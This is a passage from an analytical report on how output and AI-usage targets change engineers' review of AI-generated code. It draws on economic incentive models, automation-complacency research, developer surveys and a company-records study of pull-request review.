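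Improvements in agents can worsen the conflict between the engineer's interests and the firm's before they resolve it. Suppose an early agent gets 30% of payment changes wrong. The engineer reads them all because it is in her own interest. A newer agent gets 5% wrong, so she stops, although the firm still wants her to continue. Their interests agree again only when an agent's error rate falls below 1.2%. Engineers might therefore stop reviewing just as the tools become good, which is earlier than the firm would want.

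*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more general model. Workers in the model choose whether to do a task themselves or hand it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result. They are fully rational, but many still check less than their employer would like. Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour, such as a jump from doing the work by hand to handing it over unchecked. There is a similar jump in the example if p is 13% and there is no ratings penalty. An engineer who catches 47% of defects gains slightly from reading and so reads every such change, while one who catches 46% loses slightly and reads none.

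In the same model, a more capable AI system can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking, because they are tempted to delegate more. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using the example of a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician's time per case fell from about 173 seconds to 117, and the share of cases with every finding right fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The drop in accuracy is a difference of two cases, so the example illustrates the model but is hardly evidence for it.

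### When a measure becomes a target

In the multitask model, the extra output is real, but engineers produce it by reviewing less. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which the number no longer reliably measures what it used to. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in Britain, where statistical patterns tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audits of British universities. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

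Token use was probably never a good measure of output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software toolmaker JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer doubled her token use from one week to another, she made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those with heavy token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those with light use. This is partly because engineers also use agents for research, analysis and planning, which may be worthwhile but produce no commits. A token target makes the measure worse by encouraging engineers to use tokens for no purpose, though Agarwal and colleagues call the reports of this anecdotal.

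Amazon seems to have partly accepted the point. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports the company's warning that using AI metrics as performance targets can drive up costs. But Amazon still uses the metrics, as Tilo notes in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

A count of merged changes is a better measure, so more is lost if engineers game it. An engineer under pressure could split one change into three or have an agent tidy code that nobody uses, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of such gaming at one company with a target. Even without gaming, the multitask model still predicts that an engineer will submit eighteen real and useful changes without reading them.

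### Loyalty to the strategy

The $80 ratings penalty in the example needs an explanation, since few managers would say that they punish people for reading code. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) supplies one. When a firm relies on a supervisor's judgement to evaluate workers, the workers have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinions. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* illustrates this with a boss who wants an employee to work hard at estimating some quantity. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only compare the employee's estimate with his own rough guess. The employee then does better by moving her answer towards what she thinks the boss believes.

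Suppose a manager believes that the company's agents hardly ever make mistakes, but an engineer's experience suggests that 5% of payment changes are wrong. The manager can't easily check who is right. If the engineer reads every change, she appears to disagree with the manager, and perhaps with a chief executive who has staked the company on AI. She can appear to agree by merging quickly and using a lot of AI, as the Microsoft engineer did with pointless prompts.

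Under these criteria, a manager can learn very little about whether an engineer trusts AI-written code from seeing her merge it unread. An engineer who thinks that 1% of changes are wrong merges them unread. A sceptic who thinks 10% are wrong does the same, because although she expects to lose $100 of her own by not reading, she saves $120 of time and avoids the $80 penalty. Both appear to their manager to trust the code. Worse, the sceptic now has a reason to keep her estimate to herself, so the company loses the information it most needs to decide what to review. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to avoid incentive contracts to keep their workers honest.

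### Costs that land on colleagues

If the engineer bears a tenth of the loss, the rest falls on other people, including the firm's owners and customers and the colleague who is on call when the checkout fails. Skipping author review also moves work to the peer reviewer, who must look for mistakes that the author would have caught. The reviewer didn't make the original request, so she may need longer to notice that the agent misread it. If an author saves an hour and her reviewer spends an extra hour and a half, the team loses time even though the author's numbers improve. In the company studied by He and colleagues, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

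Peer review can also weaken the author's own reasons to read the code. Suppose the reviewer independently catches half of all defects. The author's reading now helps only when the reviewer would have missed the defect, so the author's threshold doubles from 12% to 24%. This is partly sensible, because a second reading is also worth less to the firm. But if the reviewer reasons the same way about the author, each can approve the code on the assumption that the other has read it, when neither has.

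Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, because everyone with a stake in a result bears some of the risk, and sharing a task exposes two people to that risk instead of one. For code, free-riding between author and reviewer is another reason to make one person responsible.

### Why people stop checking a machine that usually works

So far the engineer has skipped reviews on purpose. Research on pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines suggests that she might stop checking properly even if she wanted to continue. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and link it to failures of monitoring. How well people monitor depends partly on their workload and the machine's reliability. Parasuraman and Riley call underreliance "disuse" and often trace it to false alarms. Engineers could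 similarly learn to ignore an AI reviewer that flags too many harmless lines.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" uses the term "automation abuse" for when managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. This tends to leave the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. An engineer whose job has shrunk to approving the output of ten agents fits the description fairly well.

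Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An engineer who runs agents in parallel usually works under these conditions, since other agents wait for instructions while she reads one agent's change.

Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested what happens as the machine improves. In it, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés, and some of the recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly. Those with a worse one, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice. Reading code is a different task, and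 a recruiter on a short contract has little stake in who gets the job. Still, the experiment randomised who received recommendations, which makes it stronger than most existing evidence on code reviewers.

Complacency changes the example by lowering d, the chance that a reader spots a defect. If a tired engineer catches 10% of defects instead of 50%, an hour of her reading is worth a fifth as much, and the firm's own threshold for review rises from 1.2% to 6%. A rule that requires engineers to read every change could therefore tire them until they catch too few defects for the reading to be worthwhile. This is a serious argument for reviewing fewer changes more carefully.

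Incentives and complacency call for different remedies. If an engineer skips reviews because her performance criteria don't reward them, better criteria should get her reviewing again. They are less likely to help if her attention drifts because the agent is nearly always right, since even a company's founder, who bears the whole loss herself, would drift in that case.

### The same decision under other criteria

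An employer that wants more review could change what the engineer gains from it. The table applies several criteria to the example. The $80 penalty applies only in the first row.

| Criterion | The engineer's stake | She reads when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Output counts, with a penalty for reviewing | A tenth of the loss, and $80 off her ratings | 20% |
| Output counts without the penalty | A tenth of the loss | 12% |
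| Team-level incident costs, team of five | A fifth of the loss | 6% |
| Delayed outcomes | Half of the loss | 2.4% |
| Credit for review | A tenth of the loss, and $108 for each review | 1.2% |
| Full liability | All of the loss | 1.2% |

Dropping the penalty for reviewing code is the easiest improvement, because managers only have to stop treating review as a sign of distrust. But engineers would still have far too little reason to review.

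Sharing the loss from incidents across a team works only if the team is small. If ten people share the loss, each bears a tenth and nothing has improved. With twenty, the threshold rises to 24%. This arithmetic leaves out the reason teammates have to press each other to read the code. But they also have a reason to classify incidents as something else, and Goodhart's law applies to incident counts as much as to token counts.

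Under **delayed outcomes**, the manager waits, perhaps for a year, and then holds the engineer to account for defects in what she merged. If there is an even chance that she will have changed teams by then and escaped the rating, her threshold rises from 2.4% to 4.8%. Luck is a bigger problem, because her manager can learn little from one clean year about whether she reads the changes. Suppose she merges 50 changes a year and 2% contain a defect. If she reads none, she has a 36% chance of a year in which no defects get through. If she reads all of them and catches half of the defects, her chance is 61%.

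Rewards for outcomes also get weaker as AI improves. When errors are rare, an employee who does nothing gets nearly the same results as one who checks, so the employer has to offer a lot of money for a small difference in results to make checking worthwhile. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which is summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. If the employer pays a fixed sum for each correct result, the expected pay needed to sustain checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, have the same problem, though their cost may grow more slowly.

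In the example, a bonus for each correct change must exceed $240/p, where p is the defect rate, before an hour of reading pays off for the engineer. That is $24,000 at a defect rate of 1%, which the firm would pay on about 99% of changes, and $240,000 at 0.1%. If a missed defect costs $20,000, this doesn't matter, because review isn't worthwhile for the firm at those rates. But it matters for rare disasters. If a missed defect costs $2 million, review is still worth $1,000 per change at 0.1%, and no reasonable bonus for correct results would be large enough to motivate it.

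**Full liability** gives the engineer the same threshold for reviewing code as the firm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an employee who is indifferent to risk will check as much as is best for everyone when the expected fine equals the damage. This requires an employer that can detect defects and collect the fine. If it can trace only one missed defect in four to the person who approved it, the fine for a $20,000 defect has to be $80,000. Few engineers could pay that, and those who could might prefer to work elsewhere.

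Xu and colleagues also favour rewarding verified results per dollar of computing. They tested a version of this in simulations where language models played the employees. On a set of software repairs, supervisors told to get correct results cheaply used less than half as many tokens as supervisors told to keep going, and had almost the same overall success rate (48.2% against 48.8%). On the hard repairs, however, their success rate was 25.0%, against 39.8% for the supervisors told to keep going. An employer that rewards low spending on computing may therefore lose checks on the difficult changes that need them.

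**Credit for review** of $108 a change closes the gap if the engineer actually reads the code. Huang and colleagues find that when an employer can observe how hard people check, rewarding that effort widens the range of workers who verify what they delegate. But an employer usually sees only an approval, which an engineer can give in ten seconds and still collect the $108. Requiring a written comment would mostly add comments, not careful reading. Strathern observed that university audits looked less at education than at the institution's provision for it, and review credit has the same weakness. A credit above $120 would also give the engineer a reason to review trivial changes, such as edits to button labels.

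Yin and colleagues propose a way to reward the reading itself, which they developed mainly for people who label data. The employer plants known errors in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who catches one. If one change in twenty contained a planted defect, a bonus of $4,800 per catch would cover the cost of reading, however reliable the agent became. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or engineers will learn to look only for the fakes, and someone must make sure that none reaches a customer. Because the incentive no longer depends on p, the employer must also decide which kinds of change deserve it, or engineers will read everything. This looks like the most promising criterion for code that moves money, but it would be excessive for a shop's button labels.

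An employer can also keep its ratings as they are and change the rules or the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules as substitutes for pay where performance is hard to measure. Requiring an approval before each merge is such a rule, though a reviewer can approve code without reading it. They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A firm could employ reviewers on a fixed salary with no output targets, while other engineers compete on merged changes. This would protect peer review, but engineers can't delegate the author's own review, and they would still have little reason to know the code they submit.

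Finally, an employer could collect data on review without using it to rate anyone. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports a survey for the software company Harness in which 55% of developers said they would be more comfortable if improvement data were kept separate from performance data. Keeping them separate would help keep the data accurate, but it would not give engineers a new reason to read the code.

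### What the theory predicts

These arguments make predictions that records, surveys and experiments could contradict:

1. **Less review per change.** Where employers reward output and agents make it cheap, the share of changes that people read should fall, even if nobody tells them to stop. If it holds steady, either γ is close to zero or engineers care more about review than the example assumes.
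2. **The largest drop at moderate risk.** Engineers should go on reading the changes they consider most dangerous. Trivial changes should lose review too, at no cost to anyone.
3. **Approval without reading.** Where a rule requires approval, approvals should keep pace with output while written comments and reading time do not.
4. **AI use for show.** Engineers should use more AI than their work needs when managers can see the figures, and less when the figures become private. If Goodhart's law also affects merged changes, these should become smaller or more trivial after a target.
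5. **Less attention to better agents.** If complacency matters, people should catch fewer errors as agents improve, even when they bear the full cost of a mistake. If incentives explain everything, a sufficient reward should restore the checking.

The theory makes no firm prediction about total defects. If most of the unread changes have less than a 1.2% chance of a defect, a company could be better off leaving them unread. If many have a chance between 1.2% and 20%, losses should rise, perhaps months after the merge.

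## What developers report in surveys and interviews

Many developers say they use AI for show, and a sizeable minority say they merge its code without reading it. Theory predicts both kinds of report if employers' criteria affect review, but none of the main surveys and interview studies from 2025 and 2026 shows that they come from the same developers.

### Pressure to use AI

In October 2026 Adaptavist, a group of software and consulting companies, published a survey of 1,000 developers. The respondents worked in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands (Woollacott, 2026, *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*). *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% said they use AI more often than they need to, in order to meet their organisation's expectations. It also reports that 47% said their employers judge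 them by how much AI they use rather than by the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use is becoming a formal performance metric.

These answers are developers' impressions of their managers. A developer who says a metric is "becoming" formal could be describing a dashboard like those at Meta and Salesforce, or repeating a rumour about next year's performance reviews. Few engineers can see how a manager weighs token counts against quality. Mistaken impressions may affect code review about as much as accurate ones, because an engineer who believes her manager counts tokens has the same reason to use more of them whether or not she is right.

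The press made the results sound worse than they were. Sugue's article opens with the claim that half of developers use AI "mainly to show management they are adopting it". But an engineer can use AI more than necessary and still use it mainly because it helps her, for example if she needs an agent for four tasks and uses it for five. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that "most" developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI, but the figure in Sugue's account is 37%.

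Developers can also use AI too much and still read all the code it writes. The Microsoft engineer who prompted for show could be among the 52% and still have read every line they merged.

*AI Productivity Is Up. The Way We Measure It Is Falling Behind*, a report from the software company Harness, draws on a survey of 700 engineers and managers at large firms in the US, the UK, France, Germany and India. It found that 54% fear individual performance evaluations based on AI data. Only 4% of practitioners had no concerns about how employers might use such data to evaluate them, compared with 15% of managers. Part of this fear concerns surveillance. Trevor Stuart, a Harness executive, told IT Brew that managers used to see only the pull request an engineer sent in, and "now, you can see every keystroke". Nis Frome of Coderbyte, commenting on the survey, said that developers want employers to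 measure their actual performance instead of "some loose proxy". An engineer with both worries could still review all her code.

Harness writes that "code review is toil" and calls it "the overhead attached to the work". A manager who accepts that description has a reason to treat review as waste. However, Harness also recommends that employers measure review time alongside output, which would at least show them how much time engineers spend on review.

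Pressure to work faster probably discourages code review more than pressure to use AI does, since reading code takes time and uses few tokens. iStart's *Developers feel weight of AI demands* reports a survey in which 67% of developers said AI had increased the pressure to deliver faster, and 84% of engineering leaders said they had raised their productivity expectations.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, describes developers' growing distrust of what AI may do to their jobs. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from the programmer-training company Ardan Labs, presents the Stack Overflow survey partly as a guide to where confidence is growing. Both can be right, because a developer may trust an agent's code more each month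 and worry more about her career as a result. Her trust and worry don't indicate whether she reads the code.

### Developers who welcome the tools

Nearly half of Adaptavist's respondents did not say that they overuse AI, and 63% did not say that they fear losing their jobs over it. Many respondents to other surveys were enthusiastic about AI. In October 2025 Sonar, which sells automated code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 82% agreed that AI helps them code faster, 54% were more satisfied with their jobs because of it, and 58% said it had improved code quality on their team or at their company. Digitalisation World's *Decoding the AI productivity paradox in software development* reports a positive finding from the Harness survey, in which 88% of engineering leaders said that developers were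 more satisfied, though this figure reflects the leaders' view rather than developers' own answers.

In June 2026, The Adaptavist Group published *83% of developers are vibe coding, but call for more governance*, a survey of 240 developers in the US and the UK. It defined "vibe coding" as relying heavily on AI-generated code and high-level prompts. Of those surveyed, 87% said vibe coding saves them time and 74% said it makes their work more enjoyable. But in Adaptavist's October survey about pressure, 40% said that AI makes software development less enjoyable, and 41% said they would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could.

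The different questions probably explain more of the gap between the two surveys than any worsening of developers' mood over the summer. Respondents in June answered questions about a way of working that most of them had adopted, while those in October answered questions about their employers' demands. An engineer could easily enjoy building things with an agent and resent a manager who counts how often she does so. The samples also came from different countries.

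The reported benefits may also be shrinking. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved a lot over that year, so they are unlikely to have caused the drop. Developers may now spend the saved hours correcting AI output, or may have forgotten how long the work took before.

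### How much of the code developers say they check

Sonar's best-known result is that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" on a five-point scale, and Sonar counted everyone who did not "completely agree". The 96% therefore includes people who somewhat agreed, as well as anyone with calibrated trust. No agent deserves complete trust on every task, so the 4% who completely agreed are arguably the more worrying group.

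In Sonar's survey, only 48% of respondents completely agreed with "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", and another 27% somewhat agreed. The remaining quarter disagreed or took no side. "Check" could mean reading every line or just running the tests, so some of the 48% may commit code they have never read. The figures also include the 15% of respondents who only manage developers and may have no code of their own to check.

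LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, reported a much higher figure in 2026. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents to its survey of 377 engineers and leaders said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Nearly half of respondents to the same survey said that agents review their own code. In Adaptavist's June survey, 11% said they deploy AI-generated code without human review every time, and 30% said this happens at least some of the time.

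These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the engineer at the online shop reads 19 of her agent's 20 changes, including the payment retry, and skips the button label. She can't completely agree that she always checks, so she falls outside Sonar's 48%. She does review most of her AI-written code, so she fits LeadDev's 82%. If nobody else reads the label either, she is also one of Adaptavist's 30%. She is behaving sensibly, though her answer to any of the three surveys could end up in a headline. None of the surveys covered which changes people skip, which matters more than whether they ever skip one.

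Answers to LeadDev's questions about understanding suggest that the 82% includes a lot of shallow reading. Kerner reports that 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, so a team that wanted to read only the risky changes might pick the wrong ones.

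Few employers would notice if unreviewed AI-written code caused more defects. In the same survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations track token use, while 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production.

When Sonar asked developers how AI had changed their approach to code quality, 36% said they had become more rigorous in their reviews and 12% said less rigorous. In the Harness survey, 81% of engineering leaders reported that code review takes more time since their companies introduced AI. Each change could still be getting less review, as predicted, if the number of changes has grown faster than review time. For example, if an engineer makes 50% more changes and total review time rises by 25%, review time per change falls by about a sixth.

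### Who paid, and who answered

Companies that sell code-checking tools paid for much of this evidence. CodeRabbit, which sponsored LeadDev's survey, makes an AI reviewer, and both it and Sonar sell more if engineering leaders believe that people can't keep up. This interest shows mainly in the choice of headline. Sonar, for example, promotes the 96% who lack full trust over the 58% who see better code. The interest is not a reason to think that either company invented its numbers.

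According to Sonar's report, 7% of developers who don't use its code-checking program, SonarQube, say that AI adoption led to more frequent outages and incidents, compared with 4% of those who do. The report describes non-users as 80% more likely to say this, while Sonar's web page describes users as 44% "less likely" to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy SonarQube may also be more careful in other ways, so the gap doesn't show what effect the program has.

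Sonar's figure of 48% may overstate the share of developers in general who always check AI-written code. Sonar recruited respondents partly from its own user community, whose members presumably care more than most about checking code, and people tend to describe their habits as better than they are. However, the survey is more than a year old, and developers who skip a check today are relying on much better tools. Only a quarter of respondents regularly used agents at the time.

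The surveys about pressure may overstate it, because developers who resent an AI mandate have more reason to finish a questionnaire about it than those who hardly noticed it. Adaptavist's consultants would also benefit if employers followed its advice to measure outcomes instead of adoption, though the advice may still be good.

### What developers say at greater length

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large multinational software company that was promoting AI heavily. They chose 27 pairs of developers who had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but differed widely in how much they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. During eight weeks in spring 2025, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

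Many interviewees described what Miller and colleagues call the "productivity pressure paradox". Managers gave developers an AI tool and assumed they would immediately work faster. Deadlines tightened, which left developers no time to learn to use the tool well, so they went back to the methods they knew. "I know that management is expecting us to produce code faster," one said, and expected the demands to rise every year whether or not the tools justified it. Another called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers would have to give up some productivity to get better at writing prompts, which was supposed to make them more productive.

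A developer who abandons the assistant under pressure and writes the payment retry by hand knows what is in the code. Pressure can therefore reduce the amount of unread code, at least among people who haven't yet learned to delegate. This effect may have been stronger in 2025 than it would be now, since today's agents take less skill to instruct.

The pairs also show that pressure alone doesn't determine behaviour, since in every team two people with the same manager responded differently. Miller and colleagues picked the pairs for that contrast, so the pairs can't show how common such differences are. The researchers deliberately give no percentages for what interviewees said and warn that interviews can't establish causes. Some developers also welcomed attention from management. One who had stalled with Copilot planned to try again after recent messages encouraging its use, and another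 found a manager's tips helpful.

Online discussions are angrier. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a forum for programmers. "AI slop" is low-quality AI-generated content, usually produced in bulk. The researchers used an AI model to help sort the posts by theme, then one researcher checked every label and changed 234.

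One theme was mandated adoption, in which an employer imposes AI without giving developers a meaningful choice. The paper's title comes from a developer who described "a huge push for teams to adopt tools like Cursor" and thought the result was rapidly turning into slop. Another wrote that executives ran parts of the company's code through AI tools and pasted the response as the answer to every technical problem. In other posts, reviewers complained about people who had plainly not read the code they submitted. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked the people who submitted a pull request whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it when they didn't.

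Baltes and colleagues describe slop as a tragedy of the commons, in which each author saves time and leaves reviewers with more work. This matches the theory that when authors skip reviewing their own code, the work shifts to their colleagues. But the gameable metrics in the posts they studied are mostly public ones, such as the chart of activity on a programmer's GitHub profile or payments for reporting bugs, rather than criteria in performance reviews. The closest thing to a link with performance criteria was one developer's plausible guess that the promise of faster development gives other people "an extra subconscious incentive to push work through to production".

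The sample is heavily skewed towards complaints. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, which few satisfied users would write, and they dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They make no claim about how common these experiences are.

A much larger study suggests that developers outside forums also complain about careless authors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) combined 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. AI-assisted authoring increased the burden on reviewers, partly because pull requests were larger and more numerous, and partly because of "a lack of author stewardship". Respondents who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up. The strategies developers found most useful included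 company support and resources for review, and doing more of the checking before a reviewer sees the code.

### Does pressure go with skipped review?

None of these studies reports whether engineers under pressure leave more AI-written code unread than other engineers do, so they don't connect the criteria to unread code. A study would have to ask the same people about both to make that comparison. Adaptavist published figures on pressure in October and on missing review in June, but from separate samples. Sonar and LeadDev published figures on checking but none on how employers rate engineers. Harness's respondents worried about evaluation and complained about the effort of reviewing, but the company doesn't report whether those who worried reviewed less.

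About half of developers report overusing AI to please their employers, and nearly a third report sometimes shipping code that nobody has read, but these totals don't show that the pressure causes the unread code. If 520 developers in a group of 1,000 overuse AI to meet expectations and 300 sometimes deploy code without human review, anywhere from none to all of the 300 could be among the 520.

| How the two might be connected | Overusers who skip review | Other developers who skip review |
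|---|---|---|
| Only overusers skip review | 300 of 520 (58%) | 0 of 480 |
| No connection | 156 of 520 (30%) | 144 of 480 (30%) |
| Only the others skip review | 0 of 520 | 300 of 480 (63%) |

All three cases would produce the same headlines. In the first, removing the pressure might prevent a lot of unread code. In the second, it would probably save some tokens and leave review unchanged. The third looks odd but isn't absurd, since developers who really trust their agents don't need to pretend.

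Adaptavist found that 61% of developers who said AI use was being forced on them reported more anxiety about their careers, compared with 54% of the whole sample. By asking one more question, whether developers had read the last change they merged, Adaptavist could have made the same comparison for review.

Even a clear correlation could have other explanations. A company in a hurry may both count tokens and discourage careful reading, in which case dropping the token count alone would change little. Less experienced engineers may feel more pressure and also find AI-written code harder to read. In Sonar's survey, 40% of developers with up to ten years' experience said reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, compared with 29% of those with twenty years or more.

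Developers also may not answer surveys candidly, since some hide their AI use and others exaggerate it. In Adaptavist's June survey, 40% said they don't always fully disclose how much they use AI at work, partly out of concern about how others would see it. Questions about specific recent changes would help, because a developer who only intends to review code can more easily say yes to "Do you always check?" than to "Did you open the files in your last merged change?"

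The best evidence would come from asking the same engineers before and after their employer changed its performance criteria. Meta made this possible in September 2026, when it told engineers that token counts would no longer affect their evaluations. If pressure to use AI had been keeping them from reading AI-written code, they should have reported reading more of it by November.

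## What company records show about review after AI adoption

Companies record who approved each pull request and whether that person wrote a comment, so researchers can measure peer review without surveying developers. In one study, He and colleagues used such records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the company tried to double its output with AI. The share of pull requests that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but reverts did not become a larger share of the changes.

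### A target of twice as many changes

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its research and development staff, several hundred engineers, with a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Conditions for the experiment were close to ideal because the company paid for AI coding tools without spending caps and many of its code repositories were new. The company supplied its data but took no part in the analysis. The target applied to the whole organisation, and the study does not show that any individual's rating depended on it.

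The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output by slightly more than that, so new hires don't explain the rise. The company's spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

He and his colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences because a plain before-and-after comparison would also count other changes over the same months as effects of AI. Suppose one engineer starts using an agent in July and a colleague doesn't. Her output goes from 20 changes a month to 30, and his from 20 to 22. Whatever raised his output by 10% presumably raised hers too, so she would have reached 22 without the agent. The estimated effect of the agent is therefore the rise from 22 to 30,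 or 36%. The method is "staggered" because developers started in different months, so the researchers aligned each developer's data to their first month of use. In the main sample, 451 developers started using AI tools and 113 never did.

The method assumes that users and non-users would have followed the same trend without AI. Users' output was not growing faster than non-users' output before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

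On this basis, a developer's own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. Only about 12% came as soon as people adopted the tools. The rest was correlated with how much they had used them, but the cause of that part is less clear because productive people also accumulate more use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Two stricter versions of the method, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, though the second is not statistically significant. By early 2026, few non-users were left to compare with.

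The rest of the doubling occurred among both users and non-users in early 2026. It may have come from AI reviewers, from tools outside the usage logs, or from something unrelated to AI. AI's total contribution is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times, and the study can't narrow that range.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the target. Everyone received the email on the same day, so there was no group of engineers without a target to compare with. Output barely changed at that point, and He and colleagues think the target prompted people to take up the tools. That is plausible, but the study only describes what happened to review at a company with an output target.

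### Did engineers game the count?

According to Goodhart's law, the number of merged changes should have become a less meaningful measure once it was a target. He et al. looked for this effect in four ways.

The gains began when each developer started using the AI tools. Engineers who were padding their numbers would have started soon after the email, whether or not they used AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This contradicts the prediction that engineers would split their work into smaller changes after a target was set, though agents may write more lines for the same job.

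Routine work didn't account for the growth either. For a developer with typical use in April 2026, the model implies 2.1 times as many new features and 1.9 times as many maintenance changes. Longer hours explained at most about a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

These checks make crude gaming unlikely. They don't measure whether the extra code was worth having, as He and colleagues acknowledge, or whether the engineers submitting it had read it.

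### Where the reviews went

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with automated review, which covered about 19% of pull requests before the increase and about 84% after it.

The percentages alone don't show how much more work the human reviewers did, so the table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310. The counts are rough because they combine the study's rounded figures.

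| Kind of review | Share before | Share in 2026 | Count before | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Any automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests after AI adoption as before, but still fell behind. Most of the additional reviews were silent approvals, meaning the reviewer approved the change without a written comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold.

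The multitask theory predicts that when a company rewards output, approvals will keep up with volume but comments won't. This result is close to that prediction, but it has other possible explanations. Reviewers may approve without comment because they read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. They may also have less to say because agents write cleaner code, but that explanation looks weak here, since pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

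Company policy explains part of the fall in human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some engineers skipped human review under company policy. Automated review also reached nearly everyone at about the same time, whether or not they used AI to write code, so comparing users with non-users doesn't help identify the cause of the fall. He and colleagues therefore describe the fall without estimating its cause.

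Pull requests that received a written human comment never got back to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion before the growth in volume, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

Human review became less common for all code. Colleagues were as likely to review an AI-authored pull request as any other of the same size by the same author in the same month. But by April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so most of the changes that no longer got human review were written by AI.

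The study doesn't break the decline down by risk. If the 99 changes without human review are mostly edits to button labels, the company may have lost nothing. If they include many changes to how payments are retried, it has taken on a risk of failures that may not show up for months.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the model, reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, while output increased by a factor of 1.8. If less review had let much more bad code through, engineers should have had to revert a larger share of pull requests.

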